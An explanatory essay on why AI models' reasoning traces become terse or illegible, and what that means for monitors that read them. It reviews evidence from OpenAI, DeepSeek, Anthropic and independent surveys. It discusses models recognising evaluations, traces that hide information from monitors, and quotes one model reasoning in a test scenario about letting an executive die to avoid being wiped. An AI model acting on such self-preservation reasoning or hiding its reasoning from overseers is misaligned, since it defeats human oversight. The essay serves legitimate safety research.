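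In the metagaming post, OpenAI reports that the share of o3's traces with metagaming in Log Falsification rose steadily during reinforcement learning, while the number of reasoning tokens per attempt stayed roughly constant. OpenAI includes the token count to show that the rise wasn't simply due to o3 writing more. It also means that this change in content happened without the traces getting shorter.

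That doesn't rule out a length penalty. A penalty could keep traces from growing as the model learns to consider more things, in which case the average length wouldn't show the pressure to save tokens. The measurement also concerns metagaming in one test, whereas the researchers tracked vocabulary changes across five.

Compression is more plausible as an explanation of o3's clipped grammar, although the missing articles and pronouns also fit imitation of human notes. The researcher who attributed the loops to safety training compares the earlier traces to hurried personal notes in shorthand that only the writer can read. The researcher also suspects that semantic drift happens by default in outcome-based reinforcement learning and that length penalties add some compression. If so, a model could drop small words to save tokens while the meanings of the remaining words drifted for unrelated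 reasons.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

The unusual language continued in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI later found that GPT-5 seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so the attribution might not be a simple mistake. In the five test scenarios, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". Its highest rate in any scenario was about 0.35 uses per 1,000 reasoning tokens.

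Unlike most of o3's odd words, "Redwood" could be compression, since one name can replace a phrase such as "a test by a safety organisation". It could equally be a loose association that GPT-5 picked up from text about AI safety. Either way, METR's initial reading shows that a normal-looking sentence can mislead a careful reader.

METR had access to more of GPT-5's traces than it published. In answer to a question about the report, Sato said that METR had removed some longer extracts and other details from the public version, and that none of the removals affected the report's conclusions. Outsiders still can't use the remaining excerpts to estimate how often GPT-5 wrote in this way.

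In November 2025, METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, using an automated monitor and manual reading, and found several instances of language like GPT-5's. In one, the model wrote that some solutions to a programming problem might be invalid because of "code illusions". In context, the phrase seems to mean code that looks right but isn't, though METR doesn't commit to a definition.

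Another excerpt has clipped grammar but no unusual vocabulary. In this fictional scenario, an executive called Kyle is about to delete the model, and the model can cancel the emergency services coming to save his life. The model wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops" but did not cancel the call in any of the 10 runs. That fragment is easy to expand into a full sentence, so it fits the idea that models imitate human notes, though "code illusions" is harder to explain that way.

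METR found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used non-standard language less often than GPT-5, but warned that its sample was too small for confident conclusions. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* claims that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively more legible, perhaps because OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. The essay gives no measurements to support this.

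If there was such a trend, GPT-5.3-Codex interrupted it in at least one respect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model, includes Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. That is about 34 times the share for GPT-5, which was 0.016%. The share for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a reader who knew the languages or had a translator could probably follow the sentence. They were more common when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Loops waste far more tokens than a shorter foreign word would save, so saving tokens is less likely to be the main reason the model mixed languages. Unstable generation fits the pattern better, although some substitutions in the more coherent passages could still have been shorter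 than the English.

The figure measures only one kind of drift. It misses French and Spanish words, which use the Latin alphabet, and English words used with a private meaning. A model could therefore do well on it and still write as strangely as o3.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

For later models, OpenAI has published more about what monitors can detect than about how the traces read. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5. A monitor that could see only the traces did about equally well on both models on average across OpenAI's tests, but that average is weak evidence about legibility.

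The Scruples test provides some evidence about length. Most of the difference between the models came from a part in which the user suggests an answer to a moral question and the monitor must determine from the trace whether the suggestion influenced the model. GPT-5.5 frequently acknowledged the influence, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often discussed the moral question without mentioning the influence, and its traces were shorter.

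When OpenAI compared Scruples traces of similar length, the gap between the two models narrowed substantially but did not disappear, so shorter traces seem to account for much of the lost information. The traces omitted information but showed no sign of a dialect. The comparison can't show why GPT-5.6 Sol wrote less. A length penalty is one possible reason, but the two models may have differed in many other ways.

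Guan and colleagues, who developed much of the test suite for GPT-5.6, saw something similar in OpenAI's earlier training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1. They found little loss of monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the models could complete with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the traces got shorter during training and became less informative to monitors.

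Shorter traces didn't always mean less disclosure. In a test of whether coding agents destroy a user's work, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol easier to monitor than GPT-5.5 because it described its planned deletions more explicitly. The card also says that when users gave instructions about how to write the trace, GPT-5.5 often discussed at length whether to obey them, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often just followed them or failed "in a much terser way". GPT-5.6 Sol wrote less about the instructions, but that doesn't imply its sentences were harder to follow.

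The most direct official remark about compression concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026. The Stack quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the model and found its raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". The institute also found that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning.

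"Compressed" could therefore mean that Astra expressed the same steps more densely or that it left some out. The minister's summary doesn't specify which or give a cause. Besides length, one possible cause is the reported technique that gives Astra more computation before each token, which according to Gizmodo can obscure a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, but this doesn't rule out terse or unusual wording.

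Astra's traces may also have changed since that review. OpenAI's developer guide now recommends a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning tasks.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about length penalties

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly that it used a length penalty on o3 or these later models. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says that it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason and that they can produce a long chain of thought before responding, but this description doesn't specify the reward.

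OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls that model "more token-efficient", and the company's announcement of GPT-5.5 says that it completes the same programming tasks with significantly fewer tokens. A length penalty could produce this result, but so could training on shorter examples. A more capable model might also use fewer tokens because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

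The GPT-5.6 card also reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The adjustments apply to final answers during evaluation, so they are not evidence of a length penalty on reasoning traces during training.

OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces, though METR did not independently verify this. OpenAI could truthfully say this even if it had used an ordinary length penalty, because such a penalty applies to all tokens regardless of their content.

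The researcher who proposed the two-stage account of o3 has also said that everyone uses some form of length penalty. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI does, but the researcher didn't specify a model, a formula or a stage of training. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the language of OpenAI's traces changed when the company introduced a penalty.

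## Surveys of legibility across model families

Unlike OpenAI, several developers publish their models' raw traces, so outsiders can check whether o3's strange writing is typical of reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the broadest attempt, comparing 14 models. An independent replication did not reproduce its best-known result, that DeepSeek's R1 often wrote gibberish. The results for other models are more credible but harder to interpret.

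### Jose's survey of 14 models

Arun Jose took his questions from GPQA-Diamond and removed the answer choices to make them harder. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of the hard science questions that o3 had also answered in its odd vocabulary. Ten of the 14 models he tested were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

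Jose used GPT-4o to score how hard the traces were to read, with 1 for clear text and higher scores for less legible text. He considers text scoring above 5 difficult to monitor. Jose also split traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters, which were scored separately. In R1's trace for one chemistry question, the opening plainly restates the problem and scored 1. A later chunk scored 5 and contains the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where a composer's name interrupts a chemical term but the point is still clear. A chunk that scored 8 includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and R1's answer appears in the middle of similar text.

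R1-Zero had an average score of 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. The two models trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, though their final answers were always readable. A model's size had little effect on how legible its traces were.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text. DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero on V3, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning had probably caused the illegibility. Trace length weakens this comparison. Traces usually started out clear and became less legible later, and V3, which was not trained to reason at length, may have stopped before its text became illegible.

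Jose doubts that the models were just losing coherence over long text, since they went straight back to normal prose for the answer. He suggests that habits learned from human text are strongest at the start of a trace and weaken as the model reads more of its own output.

Traces were also less legible on harder questions. A length penalty doesn't obviously explain either pattern. A token saved at the start of a trace reduces the penalty as much as one saved at the end, so a model that had learned a shorthand to save tokens should use it from the beginning. But human notes often get terser as they go on, and a model that imitates them might do the same.

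### Whether the illegible text does any work

Jose tested whether QwQ relied on illegible text to reach its answers. He cut off each trace where its chunks began to score 6 or more for illegibility, gave QwQ the first part as its own reasoning, and asked it to answer immediately. QwQ gave 36% more wrong answers. The result was similar with 500-character chunks, which made it less likely that he was cutting much readable text along with the gibberish.

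But cutting off a trace removes everything that comes later, readable or not. A commenter on Jose's post pointed out that a model might lapse into nonsense, then return to plain English and work out the answer there. QwQ would do worse without the plain English even if the nonsense had contributed nothing.

Any edited trace is unfamiliar input, which could also have lowered accuracy by itself, since QwQ had learned to answer after finishing its traces. Another commenter described a model for assessing loan applications whose performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer immediately. The commenter thought the missing text had confused the model, since the reasoning seemed to serve no purpose. Jose couldn't avoid the problem by letting QwQ continue reasoning from the cut, because it very often wrote at least as much again.

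A better test would remove the illegible words from a model's traces, or replace them with dots, and then fine-tune the model on the edited traces and the original answers so that it could adjust. If accuracy recovered, the words had carried no information the model needed. One sceptic gave a 90% probability that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% in such a test. Jose expected a larger loss, at least for traces as illegible as o3's, because it is hard to tell which words matter. He had planned a similar experiment but never ran it.

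Jose also ran a test that didn't involve editing traces. QwQ answered each of 100 questions 100 times, and he compared the legibility of its traces with whether the answers were correct. Comparing attempts at the same question was important because harder questions make traces less legible and answers less accurate. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of 0.061. A correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness.

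Several things could explain why no clear link appeared. Jose thinks the odd words may prompt the model's next step without containing it, so legible and illegible traces would work about equally well. Opposite effects could cancel out, for example if long traces are both less legible and more thorough. Errors by the judge would also weaken any correlation.

A commenter's follow-up gives some support to the explanation based on length. The commenter gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers from each. The less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after the commenter controlled for length.

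Jose takes the weak correlation as evidence against an efficient private code, which he would expect to make illegible traces more accurate. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that illegible traces reflect better reasoning, but a weaker one against compression, since a compressed dialect only has to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. The follow-up tests compression more directly. The result implies that QwQ's less legible traces tended to be longer, whereas compression should have made them shorter.

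### The re-run through another host

R1's weights are public, so many companies can run the model, and they don't all set it up equally well. Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies, and it sent his to a host called Targon.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment with a different host, Novita. The writer had used R1 extensively and found even its long traces fluent, but Jose's examples looked like the near-random "token soup" that a badly configured server can produce. The re-run used Jose's code and judge, with three attempts at each of 100 questions.

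| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, whereas Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of R1's traces scored above 7. nostalgebraist got 20.3% from Jose's published data and couldn't explain the difference, but both figures are far above Novita's 0%.

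Novita's copy of R1 wrote more clearly than Targon's and also answered more accurately, which suggests that Targon's copy was the faulty one. The accuracy gap was especially large on the questions that had produced the worst traces: where the original traces averaged 7 or more, Targon's copy got 78% of answers wrong and Novita's got 48% wrong. Both hosts apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision is unlikely to explain the difference.

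nostalgebraist first tried a mixture of Novita and Microsoft's Azure, but dropped Azure because its responses often ended before R1 had given an answer. The final comparison is therefore between only two hosts. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another attempt to reproduce the R1 result, which also found no gibberish. It used Novita as well, so it confirms the re-run without testing a third host. It does rule out a change in the judge, since GPT-4o gave Jose's original traces much the same scores as before.

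Jose found the re-run "pretty convincing". He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said he should have compared the accuracy of different hosts before choosing one. He still thinks the tests of whether illegible text is useful are interesting, and he suspects the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host, though he isn't confident.

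He objected to nostalgebraist that bad answers from the illegible traces don't show the illegible text was useless, because it might help a model, but less than clear reasoning would. nostalgebraist agreed, and said the claim was only that R1 could have done better with legible traces.

It is unclear what was wrong with Targon's version. Token soup can affect answers as well as traces, yet Jose's models always returned to readable text for the answer. Perhaps the fault worsened as the output grew longer and the switch to an answer reset it, but nobody has shown this. Sampling settings may also matter, since Jose recalls that less random sampling made R1's traces more legible. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version for comparison. Hosting companies no longer offer R1-Zero, which had the highest score in the survey, and nobody has done a similar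 check of its result.

### What the judge was measuring

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reran Jose's code on QwQ, and GPT-4o rated the new traces about as illegible as the originals, possibly more so. But other language models disagreed substantially with GPT-4o when they graded the same traces with the same instructions.

GPT-4o's illegibility scores seem to reflect more than incoherence. QwQ often switches into Chinese as it reasons, and traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. But when a second model translated a random sample of the non-English passages, it judged that almost all of them made sense in context.

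QwQ's traces also got worse scores when they were full of words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and the judge often mentioned backtracking when it explained its scores. Such text shows that the model is having difficulty with a problem, but a monitor can usually still understand it. Repetition did not seem to make the scores worse.

A judge that treats hesitation as illegibility may explain two of Jose's patterns without any drift. A model is likely to hesitate more on hard questions, and perhaps also later in a trace, after its first approach has failed, so the judge would rate the traces as less legible in both cases. Some of Jose's samples did contain gibberish, but in R1 the host probably caused it.

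Small differences in the survey's scores are also an unreliable basis for ranking models. Changing the host moved R1's average by about two points, while R1-Zero and QwQ differed by only 0.8. A test that didn't ask for an overall impression would be more robust. For instance, researchers could give a weaker model longer and longer portions of a trace and check whether they help it solve the problem, though this would partly measure how good the reasoning was.

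### Two explanations for the differences between families

Legibility differs across model families even without the R1 scores. In the traces available to outsiders, o3 wrote more strangely than other developers' models, while Claude usually wrote ordinary prose. People who study these traces have argued at length online about the reason.

People on one side of the debate regard o3 as an outlier. They have read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and others, and say that all are much closer to normal English, even those from models more capable than o3. They think reinforcement learning leaves the wording of traces largely undetermined, so the wording depends on details of the training and on how the model writes when training starts. In their view, a model that already reasons in readable language can continue to do so.

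They also note that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a simple recipe and little concern for readability, and in their experience even its traces were easier to follow than o3's. If strange language were the normal result, they would expect other developers to have seen it by now. They think GPT-5 and its successors add little independent evidence because OpenAI may have trained them on traces from o3.

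The other side argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning will cause semantic drift, a change in how a model uses words, unless developers prevent it. They point to words changing meaning in o3's traces before its safety training, and to the mixed languages in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek took steps to reduce in R1. Readable traces from Gemini or Grok are weak evidence against this view, because outsiders don't know what training shaped them.

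Claude's traces lack even mild clipping, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining", which a length penalty might encourage. People who expect drift find this tidiness suspicious and think it suggests some direct or indirect pressure towards ordinary English. It could also mean that Anthropic used a weaker length penalty, or none.

Critics object that this view is very hard to refute, because illegible traces count in its favour and legible ones can be attributed to training that nobody outside the company can see. They add that training on traces doesn't reliably make them clearer, since o3's traces apparently became more repetitive after OpenAI taught it to imitate examples. Supporters reply that teaching a model to imitate examples can have different effects from rewarding it for what its trace contains.

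The two sides are also looking for somewhat different things. Someone who reads hundreds of DeepSeek traces would notice token soup, but could easily miss a gradual change in the meaning of a word like "aggregator". The readable traces are good evidence that o3's more extreme writing is not inevitable. They are much weaker evidence about semantic drift, which is all that most defenders of the default-drift view claim.

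### What Anthropic has disclosed about training on traces

Claude at first seemed to support the idea that a good starting point helps keep traces readable. Participants in the debate understood that Anthropic had stopped directly rewarding traces by the time of its Claude 4.5 models. Those models still learned from earlier models' traces before reinforcement learning, and their own traces did not become noticeably harder to read.

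Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) complicated this account. It concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic says that it does not train against monitors that read its models' traces, with two exceptions. It used tools that could see the traces to filter some of the example data from previous models. A technical error also let the reward code read traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

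*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026) lists an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Traces from Claude Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Nobody knows how much the 8% mattered, and Anthropic says it doesn't either. One commenter argued that it should have had no effect, because a program that checks whether an office task is complete doesn't need the trace. But in some cases another language model judged the response and set the reward, and it could easily have given a lower score when Claude's trace included a plan to cheat.

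Inheritance from earlier models may matter more than the errors. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". Both sides can therefore cite Claude as support, because the good starting point that one side emphasises comes partly from the training on traces that the other side suspects.

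That early pressure concerned harmful content, though, and a model can learn to leave out a bad intention without writing its other sentences more clearly. Anthropic's disclosures therefore raise doubts about whether Claude's traces are complete more than they explain why the traces are readable.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude puts less of its reasoning into its traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training meant for its answers. Claude doesn't sharply separate traces from answers and sometimes reasons in its answer, so training on how to write answers can affect its traces. This could also make the traces read more like polished prose, even if no grader ever saw them.

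Anthropic also tested whether Claude's wording carries hidden information. When it replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests it wasn't relying on private meanings in its maths. This is better evidence than Jose's truncation test because a paraphrase keeps the steps in place, and the fine-tuning Anthropic used in the evaluation should make the altered text less unfamiliar to the model. Anthropic still has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning.

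Claude's good results in Jose's survey also warrant some caution. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic replaced the longest traces, about 5% of the total, with summaries. If the survey included any of those models, GPT-4o may have graded clean summaries instead of the long traces, which were the most likely to contain illegible text.

Graders could also read reasoning traces during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis of the consequences. At least some recent models therefore don't fit a simple division between Claude, whose traces were exposed to graders, and OpenAI's models, whose traces were protected.

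### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would start with a model that already writes readable traces and train it for a long time with outcome-based reinforcement learning. No grader would see the traces, and nobody would fine-tune the model on them afterwards. Researchers would measure general legibility across checkpoints and, as OpenAI did for o3, track the meanings of particular words. Those meanings should change more as training continues if drift is the default, but stay fairly stable if starting with readable traces is enough to prevent it.

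Researchers could also vary the starting point by training one copy of a model on clear traces and another on traces like o3's, then putting both through identical reinforcement learning. Large, lasting differences between the two would support the view that the starting point matters most. Similarly strange language in both would be strong evidence against it.

Future Claude models may provide a natural experiment. Suppose Anthropic hides reasoning traces from graders but continues to train each model on its predecessor's traces. If the default-drift view is right, the language should slowly become less ordinary over several generations. Stable language would favour the other view, although Anthropic would first have to rule out spillover from how it trains Claude's answers. A single readable model right after the change would be weak evidence, because it would have inherited its style from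 its predecessor.

### Why a survey cannot isolate length penalties

Jose compared finished models, and most of their developers have not published full training recipes. The models differ in size, data, starting traces, amount of reinforcement learning and apparently even how well a host runs them, and any of these differences could affect legibility. Even if models with a length penalty wrote less clearly, a survey couldn't show that the penalty was the cause. In most cases, outsiders also don't know which models had one.

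DeepSeek's published reward for R1-Zero had no length penalty, yet R1-Zero had the worst legibility score of the 14 models in the survey. If that score is right, strange traces can arise without pressure to be brief. Given what happened to the R1 result, however, DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero mixed languages is safer evidence than the score.

An average legibility score could make a length penalty look beneficial. Suppose the first two chunks of every trace are clearly written and score 2, while every later chunk is badly written and scores 6. A trace of six chunks averages about 4.7. If a length penalty cuts the trace to three chunks, the average falls to about 3.3, although the model writes each part exactly as before. To detect a compressed dialect, researchers would have to compare passages from the same point in the trace and on the same problems.

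## Open models with published training methods: DeepSeek from R1-Zero to V3.2

DeepSeek has published enough about its training for outsiders to compare the rewards it used with the traces its models write. It trained R1-Zero (January 2025) with no length penalty and no reward for keeping to one language. It added a language reward for R1, and used both a language reward and a length penalty for V3.2 (December 2025).

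### Mixed languages without a length penalty

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for R1-Zero was

R = accuracy + format

with equal weight on the two terms. A correct maths answer earned 1 for accuracy and a wrong one earned 0, while the format term depended only on the tags around the trace. Neither term changed with length.

The closest thing to a length penalty was a cap on output, which DeepSeek set at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 for the last 2,200. Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the cap, so the lower cap had probably been cutting off some responses. That may have created some pressure to be brief on the hardest problems. But responses got longer throughout training, so any such pressure was weak.

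R1-Zero nevertheless mixed English and Chinese within single traces. DeepSeek suspects the cause was the base model, which was trained mostly on text in those two languages. The training questions were also all in English or Chinese. Such a model can write most reasoning steps in either language, and a reward for the right answer does not discourage switching between them. A Chinese word may sometimes take fewer tokens than its English equivalent, but R1-Zero was not rewarded for using fewer tokens.

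Its vocabulary also changed during training. DeepSeek counted occurrences of ten words associated with checking and changing course, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Longer responses probably account for part of the increase. These words add tokens, so the change is the opposite of compression.

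However, some of R1-Zero's ways of writing could have come from OpenAI's models rather than from people. DeepSeek says that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by those models, although it did not add them deliberately.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek started R1's training with examples drawn from R1-Zero. It sampled several traces for each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had a model translate mixed-language traces into the language of the question.

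DeepSeek made R1's prose sound natural largely for commercial reasons. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid personal pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find that more engaging. Since R1's natural-sounding prose was mostly designed, it is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does to language by default.

DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward:

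R = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace with 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones scores 0.95 if the target is English. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward. Ignoring the format reward, a correct answer after a trace written half in Chinese would get 1.5, and a wrong answer after a purely English trace would get 1. The language score therefore mainly ranks correct rollouts against each other.

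This reward is also a narrow measure of readability. A trace entirely in English words earns the full reward even if it has no verbs or uses "watchers" to mean a grading program. A model's grammar and word meanings could therefore drift without reducing this reward.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same starting examples as R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. With the reward, language consistency stayed stable, and performance was about the same on maths and slightly worse on coding.

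This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in DeepSeek's papers, and it bears on the dispute about whether a readable starting point is enough. DeepSeek took care to make the starting examples consistent, but the model still drifted towards mixed language. The paper doesn't mention a length penalty in either run. The result covers only one small model and one kind of drift, but it suggests that the effect of good examples can fade under outcome-based training.

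The scores for each stage of R1's training might seem to show a much larger drop in performance. AIME and CNMO are maths competitions, GPQA Diamond is the set of hard science questions described earlier, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Readable examples only | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
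| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| After fine-tuning on a larger set of examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The model in the second row was the base model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. It had not yet been through reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of it. That difference explains the drop, rather than the switch to readable English. The final R1 still scores about nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO and four below on GPQA Diamond, but it is far ahead on programming. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the losses to language. The 7-billion-parameter experiment is a fairer test, and there the loss in performance was small.

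The language reward alone did not make R1 readable. After the first round of reinforcement learning, some of the model's output was still "chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, then used about 600,000 others for more fine-tuning. In the second round of reinforcement learning, it also made sampling less random because the earlier setting led to incoherent text. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that even the finished R1 often produced illegible traces, but the later re-run on another host did not reproduce that result.

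### V3.2 adds a length penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists three rewards for reasoning tasks and tool-using agent tasks: a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. It gives no formulas or weights for them, so it is unclear which of the penalty designs discussed earlier the length penalty resembles, or how much reward the model could gain by dropping a few words.

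The published algorithm for V3.2 doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores. In R1's algorithm, that division could turn tiny differences in length into full-sized updates. Without it, if 16 correct rollouts differ by at most 0.05 in their length penalties, the updates stay small. Training may therefore have put less pressure on V3.2 to make small cuts in length than R1's algorithm would have with the same penalty.

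Other parts of the training recipe could also have affected the model's language. DeepSeek says that maths training can work better with only a weak penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the model, or with none, which weakens or removes one constraint on how far the model's writing can change. But DeepSeek also excluded very improbable tokens when it sampled rollouts, applied the same exclusions during the updates, and found that this helped keep the language consistent.

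The length penalty did not eliminate redundant reasoning. In tests that involved external tools, DeepSeek found that V3.2 often repeated checks it had already done, sometimes until it filled its 128,000-token context window. This weakens the idea that V3.2 had to depart from ordinary language to shorten its reasoning, because it could have saved tokens more easily by skipping the repeated checks.

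DeepSeek also trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with a reduced length penalty. On AIME 2025, Speciale used about 23,000 tokens per problem and scored 96.0%, while V3.2 used 16,000 and scored 93.1%. On GPQA Diamond, Speciale used 16,000 tokens and scored 85.7%, compared with 7,000 tokens and 82.4% for V3.2.

The safest conclusion from the three models is that languages can mix without a length penalty, since R1-Zero mixed them and V3.2 was the first of the three with a documented penalty. The effect of the penalty itself is much harder to determine, because DeepSeek also changed the base model, how the model attends to long text and the training tasks between R1 and V3.2. It also trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths and programming and used their output to teach V3.2. Any odd style in V3.2 could have come from those specialists, before its own reinforcement learning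 began.

Comparing V3.2 with Speciale would be a better test. Researchers could give both models the same puzzles and compare passages from the same point in each trace. If Speciale's sentences were as clipped as V3.2's, the length penalty would look less important. The comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data and gave it extra material and rewards for mathematical proofs.

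### Clipped sentences that save few tokens

A writer who doubts that models are inventing new languages gave V3.2 logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals and looked closely at its traces. Such puzzles are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, so the model is very unlikely to have seen any particular one, but they require only a narrow kind of reasoning.

V3.2's sentences were fairly complete at the start of a trace, with an occasional missing verb. Later they lost more verbs and many of their spaces, so that a line might read "Dg after Ct,so Dg 3 or 4" (an invented example). The writer found that as the trace went on, forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", made up a smaller share of the words, and punctuation more often had no space after it. The share of "to be" fell at several settings for sampling randomness.

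The writer acknowledges that these measures are crude. The start of a trace usually restates the puzzle, while later parts work through possible orders, which anyone would write down with fewer verbs. Still, the dropped spaces are a change in style, not just content.

V3.2 shortened the animals' names, apparently for brevity, but often saved no tokens. That doesn't fit a length penalty, though the writing otherwise looks like what one might produce. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat", "Bird", "Ct" and "Bd" are all one token. Restoring the full words in a longer passage, with no other changes, reduced it from 92 tokens to 89.

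A code developed to save tokens should not increase the number of tokens. The writer concludes that V3.2 was imitating human shorthand such as "Dg", which has fewer letters and is quicker to write but does not necessarily use fewer tokens.

The comparison is limited evidence against the length-penalty explanation. The writer restored the abbreviated words but not the missing verbs, and leaving out "is" usually saves a token. Whether leaving out a space saves one depends on how the model's tokeniser divides the text. The count shows only that the abbreviations were inefficient in one passage, and the style as a whole may still save tokens.

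### A typing mistake from a model that doesn't type

V3.2 also put occasional Chinese words into English traces, despite the language-consistency reward. Most made sense, such as the word for "at least" in a comparison. If DeepSeek used the same formula as for R1, two Chinese words in a 5,000-word trace would lower the reward by only 0.0004, so training could easily have left a few in.

The best evidence for imitation is a mistake in one of these Chinese phrases. A model's trace contained the meaningless 也不知到 where 也不知道, roughly "also don't know", would fit. The last characters are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing from a list of characters, so it is easy to pick the wrong one.

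A language model doesn't type by sound, so there is no obvious explanation for this mistake unless the model learned it from people who do. There would also be no reason for keyboard errors to appear in a private code. The sceptical writer has seen a few similar errors and takes them as a sign that the model draws on text by people who were thinking quickly and not correcting themselves.

This is persuasive evidence of where the phrase came from, but weaker evidence of why it appeared in that trace, because a model could learn a common misspelling from ordinary web pages and use it in any kind of Chinese text. The writer also claims more broadly that the shorthand in hundreds of traces from various open models always looked human, but this claim rests on personal impressions.

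### Can a penalty favour human shorthand?

The model picked up the style by imitation, but a length penalty could still explain why it uses the style so much. If hurried notes are shorter on average than full sentences and just as accurate, the penalty will favour the whole style, including the abbreviations that waste tokens.

Training would be slow to correct those abbreviations. Three extra tokens in 92 would come to about 500 in a trace of 16,000, and rollouts for the same problem can easily differ by more than that because one includes an additional check. Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, so "Dg" can be reinforced when the rollout is shorter for other reasons. One person replied to the writer that a model's shorthand may reflect what human shorthand looks like rather than what is efficient for the model.

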